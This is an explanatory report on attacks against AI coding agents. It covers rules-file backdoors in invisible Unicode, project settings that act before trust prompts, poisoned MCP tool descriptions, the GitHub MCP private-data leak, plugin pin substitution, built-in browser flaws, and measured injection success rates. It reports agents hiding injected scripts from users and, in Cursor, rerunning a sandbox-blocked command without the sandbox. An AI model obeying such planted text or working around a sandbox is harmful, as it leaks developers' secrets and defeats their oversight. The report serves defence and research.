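Small models that run on a developer's own computer may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 21.7% of package names from such models as invented, but only about half of those were missing from PyPI, the main Python registry, so the true rate of invented names in that test was closer to 11%. The other flagged names were registered but had suspicious details, often a name close to that of a well-known project, and an agent could install any of them without an error.

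## Vulnerability reports: rules and settings files that load by themselves

A downloaded project can influence a coding agent before the developer types a request, because harnesses automatically load certain files from the project folder. Some of these files, such as rules files and skills, contain instructions for the model and do harm only if the model follows them. Other files contain settings that the harness applies, such as hooks, permission rules, a list of MCP servers to start, or the address the harness sends its requests to. A harmful setting can take effect without the model, so training the model to resist prompt injection does not protect against it.

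### What happens when a folder opens

Harnesses use a trust prompt to stop a stranger's project from doing anything before the developer has agreed to it. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes how Gemini CLI does this, and the order is roughly the same in other agents:

1. The developer starts the agent in a folder it has not opened before.
2. The harness scans the folder for configuration. Gemini CLI lists the commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and settings it finds, and flags dangerous ones, such as a setting that disables the sandbox.
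3. The trust prompt appears. Until the developer answers, nothing from the project should run and none of its settings should apply.
4. If the developer accepts, the harness applies the project's settings, starts its MCP servers and runs any hooks set for the start of a session.
5. The developer types a request and the usual loop begins, with the project's rules files in the prompt and any permission rules from step 4 in force.

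If the developer declines, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings, doesn't connect to any MCP servers and asks before running any tool. It saves the answer and does not ask again about that folder. Google describes the whole feature as off by default, and step 3 does not happen when it is off.

Vendors have generally treated it as a vulnerability when a project can act before step 3. They disagree with researchers about what a project may do after that step.

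### Instructions nobody can see

Developers often copy rules files from public collections. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this. Karliner's company, Pillar Security, calls the attack the Rules File Backdoor.

The rules file in the demonstration looked like harmless advice on writing web pages, but it also contained instructions in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape, such as marks that join letters or set the direction of text. An editor may not show these characters, but the model still receives them and can read a message encoded in them.

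Karliner asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The page it wrote loaded a script from an attacker's site, which the agent left out of its reply. The hidden text had presented the script as a security requirement and told the model not to mention it. Karliner demonstrated the same attack in GitHub Copilot. At the time, GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes did not show the hidden characters either, so a maintainer could approve the file without seeing them.

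Cursor replied in March 2025 that the risk was the user's responsibility, and held that position after seeing a more detailed demonstration. GitHub said users must review what Copilot suggests. Neither company treated the attack as a flaw in its agent, so there was no patched version to install. On 1 May 2025, GitHub did begin showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning helps reviewers, but an agent working on a local copy still reads the hidden text.

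Invisible text has drawbacks for an attacker. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, reports that an invisible version of another attack worked several times but much less reliably than visible text. Models often refused it, and the VS Code editor usually marks invisible characters.

Attackers can also put instructions in places that people are unlikely to check. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack on version 0.28.0 of Copilot Chat that put an instruction in a file name. The harness included the project's file names in the prompt, and the model opened the file and followed the text inside. The attack did not work every time, and some of its steps needed the user's approval.

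### Settings that took effect too early

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws in Claude Code that they found for the security firm Check Point. All three involved configuration files in the project folder.

The researchers began with a hook that opened the calculator program at the start of a session. When they accepted the trust prompt, the calculator opened immediately. They had expected Claude Code to ask again before running the hook, because the prompt had said that it might execute files "with your permission" and it did ask before running ordinary shell commands. Anthropic responded by making the warning in the trust prompt more explicit.

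The new warning mentioned MCP servers, which Claude Code starts by running commands listed in a project file. Donenfeld and Vanunu then looked for a way to start a server without the user's consent. Claude Code had two settings that approved a project's servers automatically, so that colleagues could share tools without each setting them up. A project could include these settings and approve its own servers. When the researchers tried this, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before they had answered it. This flaw is CVE-2025-59536.

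The last flaw, CVE-2026-21852, could expose a user's API key, the secret that gives access to an Anthropic account, without running a command. A project could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user answered the trust prompt. If the address belonged to an attacker's server, the attacker could collect the key as soon as somebody started Claude Code in the project's folder.

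An attacker with the key could run up charges on the account. If the key belonged to a shared workspace, the attacker could also read, replace or delete files that colleagues had uploaded there.

Donenfeld and Vanunu say that Anthropic fixed the leak by delaying all requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. But Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a report from May 2026, says that the fixed version no longer accepts the address from a project's settings. With only a delay, the attacker would still get the key once the user accepted the prompt.

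Two more Claude Code flaws followed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues list CVE-2025-65099, in which a poisoned configuration file ran code before the trust prompt appeared. Adversa AI lists CVE-2026-33068, in which a project could skip the prompt by selecting the mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic fixed the second flaw in version 2.1.53. As with the Git flaws, Anthropic dealt with one dangerous setting at a time, and Adversa AI argues that it should have reviewed every setting a project can supply.

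### When text can change the settings

An attacker who can supply only text may still change the settings if the agent is allowed to edit them. Embrace The Red found that Copilot's agent mode in VS Code could write to project files without approval, including one that held the editor's settings. Injected text in a source file, web page or bug report could lead the agent to add a line to that file that turned off all confirmations. The change took effect at once, and the agent could then run shell commands without approval.

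This flaw is CVE-2025-53773. Liu and colleagues call it CVE-2025-62222, but Microsoft's *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) uses that number for a different flaw. To exploit that flaw, the attacker writes a malicious GitHub issue (a bug report or request filed with a project), and the user has to turn on a particular mode for it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in version 0.32.5 of the Copilot Chat extension.

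The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official entry for the settings flaw, links to Embrace The Red's post. It lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although the demonstration used VS Code, a separate product. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzuk also found the flaw, and Microsoft was already tracking it when Embrace The Red reported it.

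Assaf Levkovich of the software company JFrog discovered a flaw in Cursor's command-line program, which JFrog's *Cursor CLI Untrusted Project RCE* (2025) explains. Cursor loaded a settings file from the project that could override some of the user's own settings. An attacker could use that file to permit shell commands, then use a rules file in the same project to tell the model which command to run. If the user downloaded the project and asked the agent anything, the command would run without their approval, as long as the model followed the instruction.

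A related Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-61593, let attackers use injected text to rewrite the agent's protected settings file. According to the CVE Program (2025), this worked on file systems that ignore capitalization in file names. Embrace The Red adds that developers often use several agents on one project, so an attacker could get one agent to change another's settings.

The table describes the main flaws. BeyondMachines, a security news service, lists the fixed versions of Claude Code, and the CVE Program (2025) gives the affected versions of Cursor.

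| Flaw | Discoverer | Affected versions | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hooks (no CVE number in Check Point's account) | Donenfeld and Vanunu | Before 1.0.87 | Project commands ran after the trust prompt with no further question | Clearer warning, August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code | Donenfeld and Vanunu | Before 1.0.111 | MCP servers started before the user answered the trust prompt | Servers wait for approval, September 2025 |
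| CVE-2026-21852, Claude Code | Donenfeld and Vanunu | Before 2.0.65 | API key went to the attacker's server | December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-53773, Copilot | Embrace The Red, Vervier and Marzuk | Visual Studio 2022, from 17.14.0 to before 17.14.12 | Injected text turned off approvals | August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-61592, Cursor command-line program | Levkovich | 1.7 and below | Project settings permitted commands that a rules file requested | Build 2025.09.17-25b418f |

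### One change, many sessions

An injection on a web page normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it. But if the agent copies the attacker's text into a rules file, the harness loads that text in every later session.

The text can also spread to other people. Suppose an agent adds a harmful line to AGENTS.md, and the developer commits the file (records the change in the project's history) along with forty others. Colleagues download the new version, and their agents read the line the next time they start. Settings can spread the same way. Anthropic recommends keeping a team's shared permissions, hooks and MCP servers in the project's own settings, which Git distributes to everyone working on the project.

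Deleting the line from the original project may not be enough. Karliner notes that poisoned rules often survive when somebody forks a project (copies it to develop separately). A hijacked agent could also write the same text into a developer's other projects, which Embrace The Red compares to a virus. Attackers have since released malware that plants such files.

The developer's original approval also stays in force after the project's configuration changes. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes a project whose configuration is harmless when the developer accepts the trust prompt. Months later, someone with access to the project changes the command that starts one of its MCP servers. The developer downloads the latest version of the project and opens the agent, which runs the new command without showing another prompt. The change could come from someone using a stolen account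 or from a contributor who joined long after the developer approved the project.

Mindgard, a security company, found this behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It also found nine other routes in Claude Code, some of which ran commands and others leaked data or injected instructions. In Codex, a project's configuration could also affect the sandbox mode and the approval policy.

Mindgard proposes that the harness store a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, when the user approves the configuration. At each start, the harness would compute the hash again and, if it had changed, show the user the difference and ask for approval again. Codex already computes such a hash but does not use it for this purpose.

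Other products have similar protection. Cursor once tied its approval to an MCP server's name, so an attacker could keep the name and change the command. Cursor fixed that flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in 2025. VS Code asks users to confirm trust again when an MCP server's configuration changes.

### What does clicking "trust" mean?

Mindgard reported its findings in February 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Adversa AI argued in May that users don't understand what they are accepting even the first time.

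Since version 2.1, the question in Claude Code's trust prompt has been whether this is "a project you created or one you trust", with a notice that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". But a project can still approve its own MCP servers, which start as soon as the user accepts the prompt. They run outside the sandbox and can read SSH keys, cloud credentials and other projects on the same machine. Adversa AI argues that a reasonable user reads the question as "trust the code inside it", not as permission to run programs with access to the rest of the computer.

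Adversa AI tested four command-line agents that prompt the user to accept a project. Gemini CLI's prompt named each MCP server, and Cursor's warned about MCP servers in general. The prompts in Claude Code and Copilot did not mention MCP servers. In all four agents, pressing Enter accepted the project and could start its servers. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* compares Claude Code's prompt to the browser warnings that almost everyone clicks through.

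Claude Code's warnings about project settings were also inconsistent. If a project tried to turn on the mode that bypasses permission checks, Claude Code showed a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. It showed no such warning when a project approved its own MCP servers, even though those servers run immediately and the bypass mode has no effect until the model requests an action.

Anthropic told Adversa AI that the trust prompt is the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, and that a user who accepts it consents to everything the configuration does. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because servers started before the user answered the prompt, whereas servers that start after the user accepts are doing what the user agreed to. Anthropic said the red warning was extra protection for one feature and did not mean that the other feature lacked a boundary.

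Anthropic told Mindgard that trusting a project includes trusting later changes to it, which teams should check through code review. OpenAI argued that repeatedly asking users to approve changes would cause approval fatigue, especially if several tools asked about the same change. Google said the behaviour was intended. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* says that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, so Anthropic's reasons come mostly from the researchers' accounts.

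Microsoft declined Tenable's report about file names on similar grounds. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains more plainly than Claude Code's prompt that users are deciding whether the editor and its extensions can run a project's code "without your explicit approval". It advises users to leave a folder in Restricted Mode if they are in doubt.

The vendors are right that developers who trust a project often run its code anyway, for instance when they run its tests. But tests can run inside a sandbox, while these MCP servers start outside it, before the developer has asked for anything.

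Anthropic's earlier decisions also weaken its argument about consent. In August 2025 it published a security advisory for the hooks flaw and made the warning clearer, even though the hook ran only after the user had accepted the trust prompt. According to Adversa AI, the prompt before version 2.1 warned that a project's MCP file could execute code, and it gave users the option to trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled. Version 2.1 removed both the warning and the option.

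Mindgard has the stronger case on later changes, because no prompt, however well worded, can show a user what somebody will add later. Mindgard expects repeat prompts to be rare, since these files seldom change. It gives no measurements, but Cursor and VS Code already prompt users again, so the extra interruptions are probably tolerable.

According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, a project's MCP servers have a separate approval prompt, though some sessions skip it. This would address much of Adversa AI's objection, as long as a project's own settings cannot approve the servers. Companies can also turn off automatic approval for all their developers through centrally managed settings, but Adversa AI's Alex Polyakov told Help Net Security that few seem to do so.

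The consent argument is weakest in build pipelines, where nobody is present to answer a trust prompt. Adversa AI showed that Anthropic's official GitHub component for running Claude Code skipped the prompt and enabled the project's MCP servers automatically. A stranger could propose a change that added a server, and when the pipeline ran Claude Code on that change, the server would start with access to any secrets available to the job. When Gemini CLI's trust feature is on, it stops with an error in an untrusted folder unless whoever runs the pipeline has chosen to skip the check.

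## Vulnerability reports: MCP servers, plugins and built-in browsers

An MCP server is a program, so a developer who accepts a project's servers agrees to run them. Each server also supplies text that the model reads, and many have a token for an outside service. An attacker can therefore do more with an MCP server than with a settings file. Plugins and built-in browsers raise similar problems because they also expose the agent to other people's code and text.

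### How a local server starts

A server on the developer's own machine starts in much the same way in every harness:

1. The harness reads a configuration entry. The entry has a name for the server, a command with its arguments, and often environment variables that contain a secret.
2. The harness runs the command as an ordinary process with the developer's permissions. The harness and the server then exchange messages through the program's standard input and output, an arrangement known as STDIO.
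3. The harness requests a list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and the expected arguments for each one.
4. The harness adds the descriptions to the prompt. The model now receives them whether or not it ever uses the server.
5. When the model requests one of the tools, the harness passes the arguments to the server. The server does the work, using its own credentials if it needs them, and the harness adds the result to the prompt.

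The harness has to run the command in step 2 to check whether it starts an MCP server. If the command starts some other program, the harness reports a failed connection, but by then the program has run.

Some servers run on another company's computers, and the harness reaches them over the internet. They need no start command, but their descriptions and results enter the prompt in the same way.

| Opening | Who can use it | Does the attack depend on the model? |
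|---|---|---|
| Start command | Anyone who can change the configuration | No |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever controls the server | Yes |
| Tool results | Anyone who can add text to the data the server reads | Yes |
| Credentials | Whoever controls the server, or anyone who can steer the agent | Only if the server itself is honest |

### The start command

Two flaws in Cursor in 2025 let an attacker choose the command it ran. In Aim Security's demonstration of the first, CVE-2025-54135, a developer had connected Cursor to the workplace chat service Slack. The attacker posted a message in a public channel, and the developer asked the agent to summarise recent messages. The attacker's message led the agent to add a server to Cursor's configuration, and Cursor ran that server's command straight away.

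This attack started with prompt injection, so it depended on the model until the file was written. According to the official CVE entry, Cursor required the user's approval to edit an existing configuration file of this kind but not to create one, so projects without such a file were exposed. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

In the second flaw, CVE-2025-54136, Cursor tied its approval to a server's name. Check Point showed that an attacker with write access to a shared project could replace a command that a colleague had already approved. Cursor then ran the new command every time the colleague opened the project. Since version 1.3, Cursor asks for approval again after any change to the server's entry. Mindgard's later findings in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI suggest that the mistake was easy to make.

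In 2026 researchers disclosed that Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, loaded MCP servers automatically, without giving developers a chance to check the command first.

### Tool descriptions

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described an attack it called tool poisoning. Its example was an MCP server with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also contained hidden instructions for the model to read the developer's SSH key and Cursor's MCP configuration file, and to pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. The model was instructed to explain the arithmetic to the user without mentioning the files.

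Cursor's agent followed the instructions in the description. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but it showed a shortened version of the arguments, so the user could not see the full stolen key. The addition still worked correctly.

A poisoned description can do harm even if the model never calls the tool it describes. In another of Invariant's examples, one server's description contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address, and the model followed it using an email tool from a different, trustworthy server. Checking each server separately would not show that the trustworthy one was at risk. A server can also change its descriptions after the user has approved it, which Invariant called a rug pull. This is the same weakness as in CVE-2025-54136, except that the description changes instead of the start command.

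Invariant's demonstrations don't give a success rate, so experiments on MCP clients (the harnesses that connect to servers) are better evidence of how often poisoned descriptions work.

### Results and credentials

An MCP server that isn't malicious can still deliver an attack. In May 2025 Invariant demonstrated this with GitHub's own MCP server, which lets an agent read and change projects on GitHub. The user had one public project and several private ones. A stranger filed an issue on the public project, asking for more information about its author and saying that the author did not care about privacy.

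The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the stranger's request, opened the private projects and published what it found there in a proposed change to the public project, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move abroad. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's newest models.

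GitHub's server worked as documented, so there was no faulty code to fix. It alone met all the conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta, since it supplied the stranger's text, the private data and the place to publish that data.

The injection could expose private data because the server's token covered all of the user's projects, although the task concerned only one. A token for the public project alone would have prevented this. Invariant recommended limiting an agent to one project per session and giving it no more access than the task needs.

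The harness passes a malicious server its own token at startup, so the server doesn't have to trick the model to get it. It may also be able to get other servers' tokens. Developers often keep these in the configuration file, which is one reason Invariant's poisoned calculator targeted that file.

### Is the start command a flaw in the protocol?

In 2026 researchers and the protocol's maintainers disagreed about who should secure the start command. Anthropic created MCP and published code that other companies use to build it into their products. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that this code contains a vulnerability that is "an architectural design decision" rather than an ordinary programming error. In every programming language Anthropic supports, the code runs whatever command the configuration contains. OX Security traces more than 30 disclosures and at least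 ten CVEs in other products to this behaviour.

Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic reasoned that a change to the configuration file needs the user's explicit permission. LangChain, which makes a widely used framework for building agents, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO servers, and held the developers who use the code responsible for securing them.

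Most of the industry agreed with Anthropic. CSO Online's *RCE by design* lists Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor among the products with this behaviour, and says the maintainers either intend it or consider other controls sufficient.

Anthropic is right about developers who write the entry themselves, since the entry is meant to name a program to run and they could run the same program from the shell. The entry becomes dangerous when someone else can write it, which OX found was possible in some products. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, describes an attack on Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent. Hidden instructions in a web page led the agent to add a dangerous command to the MCP configuration. Windsurf applied the edit and ran the command without asking the user, so Anthropic's argument about permission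 does not apply there.

OX wanted Anthropic to change the shared code so that every product built on it would be safer at once. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides strongly with OX, lists four proposals:

- Servers would start from a manifest, a fixed description of what to run, instead of from any command string.
- The code would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using a STDIO configuration whose arguments can vary.
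- Marketplaces would require signed manifests from publishers whose identity they had verified.

OX's own findings count against relying on the second proposal. Upsonic and Flowise, two tools for building agents, already restricted which commands an MCP configuration could contain. But both allowed npx, a standard program for running JavaScript packages, which can also run other commands. Shell allowlists failed in Li's tests for the same reason. Blocking npx would prevent this but would also break the many servers that use it to start.

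The other proposals would help more, though none of them identifies who wrote an entry. The shared code receives a command but cannot determine whether it came from the developer, a downloaded project or an injected instruction. The harness often has this information, so it is the better place for the check. But OX makes a reasonable point about defaults. If the shared code refused to start a server until the product confirmed that a user had approved the exact command, a company that forgot the check would ship a product that did not work rather than an unsafe one.

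The specification takes Anthropic's view of who is responsible. Its November 2025 version acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and it leaves most of the work to clients. The main rules in that version and its accompanying security guidance are these:

| Opening | Rule |
|---|---|
| Start command | A client that offers one-click installation of local servers must first show the exact command in full, warn that it will run code, and get the user's approval. It should run the server in a sandbox with few privileges. |
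| Tool descriptions | Clients must treat a tool's annotations (notes on how it behaves) as untrusted unless they trust the server. |
| Tool calls and results | Clients should show the user a call's arguments before sending it, and should check results before passing them to the model. |
| Credentials | A server must not accept tokens that were issued for some other service. |

Showing the arguments in full would have let a user who read them see the stolen key in Invariant's demonstration. The rule on start commands concerns one-click installation, so it is debatable whether it covers servers that arrive in a project's files. No rule about tokens would have prevented the GitHub leak, because the server used a valid token for its intended service.

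### Plugins and the pinned version

A plugin packages several add-ons for a developer to install together. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the company behind Cursor and the software firm Vercel published a common plugin format in August 2026. The format combines skills with MCP server settings, so one installation can add both instructions for the model and commands for the harness to run.

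Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs outside a sandbox with the user's full permissions. It adds that if the plugin isn't pinned to a specific version, a user who reinstalls it gets whatever is on its main branch at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who updates.

The usual remedy is pinning. A marketplace, which is a catalogue of plugins and their download locations, can list each plugin with a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. Someone reviews that snapshot, and the agent should install only the reviewed one.

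*Plugin4Shell*, a report that the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, shows that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not enforce the pin. All four requested the pinned snapshot from Git but never checked what Git returned. Git allows a branch (a named line of development) to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash (Constantin, 2026). When the same string matches both a branch and a snapshot, the command the agents used picks the branch. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would report a clean installation of the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a variant of this flaw that relied on a different name.

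The fix is a short check after the code is downloaded. The agent works out which snapshot it has and stops if it isn't the pinned one. Mindgard's proposal for changed project settings uses the same idea of approving something's contents rather than its label.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages in late September:

| Agent | Status | What the vendor's pages showed |
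|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, June 2026 | Release notes with no mention of the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | Google does not plan a fix | Google had moved consumer users to another product |

According to GitHub's Copilot documentation, later branch changes would not affect a pinned installation, so a careful company had good reason to rely on pinning. Digital Matters found no CVE for the flaw and no advisory from any of the four vendors, so a security team that tracks flaws by CVE number would have had nothing to look up. Nor could the team have learned from Anthropic's release notes that the update mattered.

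AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent can install the substituted code without any action by the user. The term is accurate for someone who already has the plugin, but the attacker must first control the plugin's repository, for example through a stolen account or an abandoned project. Such takeovers do happen, and AIR's earlier research on them involved 925 skills already in use.

The risk is narrower still because the branch-name version of the attack depends on where the plugin is hosted. AIR notes that a marketplace could block this version by accepting only hosts that reject the branch names it uses, which in practice means GitHub. A plugin hosted on GitHub was therefore not exposed to it in Claude Code, Codex or Copilot, although the variant in Gemini CLI did not depend on the host. AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents is based on how many people use these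 products, not how many had a plugin that an attacker could have replaced.

AIR sells its own marketplace and says its customers were not affected. It also presents Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, but Pillar Security had described poisoned rules files eighteen months earlier. The technical finding does not depend on either claim, and the fixes in Claude Code and Codex support it.

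### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview a web page it has built or read documentation. Knostic, a security company, showed that a rogue MCP server could take over Cursor's built-in browser and then compromise the developer's workstation. The same attack worked as an ordinary editor extension, which suggests that the underlying problem is the permissions these add-ons have rather than MCP itself.

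The security company Forever Security attacked these browsers through a web page or a file. On 29 October 2026 it published flaws in five products under the name EMBRACE. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) describes three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser can write to the address bar. Vendors had relaxed their browsers' restrictions to make them more useful to an agent, and one of these rules failed in each of the five products.

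| Product | What the attacker could do | Status on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read files anywhere on the computer | Unpatched. OpenAI said it was working on a fix |
| VS Code | Read files anywhere on the computer | Unpatched. Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the computer | Anthropic accepted a report of the flaw but had not announced a fix |
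| Cursor | Run a program after one key press | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address | Fixed in 1.1.29 on 13 October |

Most of these dates and replies come from *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen adds that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

The file-reading attack begins with a project that looks like a dull financial report. The developer asks the agent to set it up as the README says. The agent offers a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicks it. Nothing visible happens, but code in the page searches the disk and sends out what it finds. On Forever's test machine, the stolen data included SSH keys and tokens for publishing packages.

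Codex did not restrict which files a local page could read. VS Code and Claude Desktop let a page read only files in its project folder, but did not apply that limit to background scripts the page started. As with the shell checkers, both vendors had blocked the obvious way to reach other files but missed another way.

Microsoft declined Forever's report because users decide through Workspace Trust whether to trust a project. Anthropic gave the same reason for declining the report Forever filed on 23 July, but it accepted Noma Security's report of the same flaw, filed the next day. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, told Zorz that people accept the trust prompt because the tool is unusable otherwise, and that the prompt therefore "provides zero protection to the user".

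That is too strong, since some developers do decline. But Microsoft's reason has the same weakness here as for MCP servers, because a developer who trusts a project may still sandbox the agent's commands, and the browser provides a way around the sandbox. VS Code also restricted local pages to the project folder, which would have been pointless if trusting a project meant giving it access to the whole disk.

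The Copilot flaw let a page report a false address, such as that of GitHub's login page, to both the address bar and the agent. A developer might then type a password into the attacker's page, and an agent told to work only on one site could be on another without any sign of it. It did not expose files or run code. GitHub found and fixed the flaw before Forever reported it.

In Cursor, any web page could insert text into the box where the developer writes to the agent. Forever's page displayed a button labelled "Start setup" with an instruction hidden behind it. The agent turned the instruction into an install command, and the developer only had to press Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the installation, but the agent ran the command again without the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to. The package's install script then started a program on the computer.

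Forever found that the result depended on the model but gives no success rate. A model trying to finish a task may try to work around a blocked command, as it would a missing package. Cursor let the agent partly decide whether to work around the block, so the sandbox protected the developer only until the agent tried again.

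## Experiments with instructions planted in code projects

Researchers measure an attack's success rate by planting the same material in many projects, giving an agent ordinary tasks and counting how often the attack works. The four experiments below all used attacks fixed in advance, whereas attackers can adapt theirs over many tries. Success rates ranged from under 10% to over 80%, mostly because the experiments measured different things.

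### Instructions in a rules file

The rates of 41% to 84% that Liu and colleagues cited in 2026 come from tests on 2025 products. For *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), Liu, Zhao and colleagues built a testing program called AIShellJack and ran it on Cursor 1.2.2 and on GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102.

The researchers wrote 314 malicious instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods. Some were instructions only to collect information, such as a list of environment variables. Others were instructions to create user accounts, schedule tasks or retrieve stored passwords. For each test, they put one instruction in a rules file from a popular public collection, opened a matching project and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does). Both products ran commands without asking. Each of the 2,826 tests ran once,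 for up to three minutes.

These are the success rates on one TypeScript project:

| Model | Cursor | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen automatically by Cursor | 83.4% | Not applicable |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Cursor's automatic mode ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects.

An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command resembling the one the instruction called for, even if the command did not finish the job. Two researchers checked 339 of the program's verdicts by hand and agreed with 99.1% of them. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything intended. The headline success rates are a poor guide to the chance of data theft, because only nine of the 314 instructions tried to send data out. Those worked 55.6% of the time in Cursor's automatic mode, compared with 91.1% for commands that only explored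 the machine.

The attacker's wording mattered far more than the developer's wording. The researchers repeated 20 of the attacks in Cursor with different framings of the planted text, and between 0 and 19 worked, depending on the framing. When they varied the developer's request instead, between 15 and 19 worked. The 84% rate therefore applies to well-worded attacks, and poorly worded ones could all have failed against the same product.

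### Code that runs with the tests

An attacker can also plant code and wait for the agent to run it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Payload* with a benchmark called CIPR, mainly on Codex 0.130.0 with the model GPT-5.4. They used 20 popular projects written in Python, JavaScript, C or Java.

The planted code read a system file and sent its contents to a server the researchers controlled. They put it in either a file that controls how the project is built or a test file. In half the runs, the harmful command was in that file itself, and in the other half, the file called a separate script containing it. None of the planted material was addressed to the model. An attack counted as successful only if the server received the data.

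The researchers combined four tasks, four ways of wording the request, three sets of skills and rules, 20 projects and two versions of the attack. That made 1,920 runs, of which they could score 1,917. Codex ran everything without asking for approval.

| Task | Poisoned file | Data stolen | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Prepare the environment | Build file | 24.9% | 34.9% |
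| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Three of the tasks had the same kind of file poisoned, so the large gap between running the tests and fixing a bug comes from the task itself. An agent fixing a bug may run only a few tests and never reach the poisoned one. The comparison with preparing the environment is less clear, because both the task and the file changed.

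An attack that runs through a project's tests is hard to notice because the agent does nothing unusual. The developer asked for the tests, and the test program loads the poisoned file automatically. Training the agent to refuse suspicious instructions doesn't help, because the attack doesn't give it any.

In the runs without added skills or rules, Codex opened the poisoned file in 72.3% of the cases where it was running tests and 86.4% of those where it was preparing the environment, so it often had a chance to become suspicious of the code. But after opening the file, it warned the user in only 11.3% of the test-running cases, compared with 35.7% of the preparation cases. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat build files as something to check and test files as something to run.

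The example is axios, a widely used JavaScript library. While preparing the environment, Codex found a suspicious install command and warned the user before running it. When told to run the tests, Codex read the poisoned file, gave no warning, and continued fixing failures and rerunning the tests. The reported figures also imply that in about 8% of the test-running cases, the data leaked without Codex opening the file.

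The experiment had no human comparison group, so it does not show how many of these thefts would also have happened if a developer had run the tests by hand.

Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce thefts. The rules included never running unverified code and asking before making network requests.

| Added instructions | Data stolen | Agent warned the user |
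|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary skills | 25.5% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary skills and security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% |

The differences in theft are small enough to be chance. Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came while the malicious code was running or after it had finished. A rule in the prompt can change what the model requests, but it cannot stop a test program that has already started. A rule about network requests also doesn't fit this attack well, since the agent requested a test run and the planted code made the connection. A late warning can't get the data back, but it does let the developer replace a stolen password.

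The wording of the developer's request had a small effect here too. Very short, vague requests led to theft in 20.5% of runs, compared with 25.8% for plainly worded ones. In one project, a vague request led Codex to run two test commands instead of six, and it stopped before reaching the poisoned tests, so the lower rate doesn't mean that vague requests made Codex more careful.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

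Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared seven MCP clients in November 2025. They connected each client to a malicious MCP server and made an innocent request, such as adding two numbers. The tool descriptions contained one of four attacks:

- Read private files and pass their contents to the tool, much as in Invariant's poisoned calculator.
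- Record every tool the user's agent calls, along with the request that led to it.
- Show a link that hides its real destination.
- Download a script from the internet and run it.

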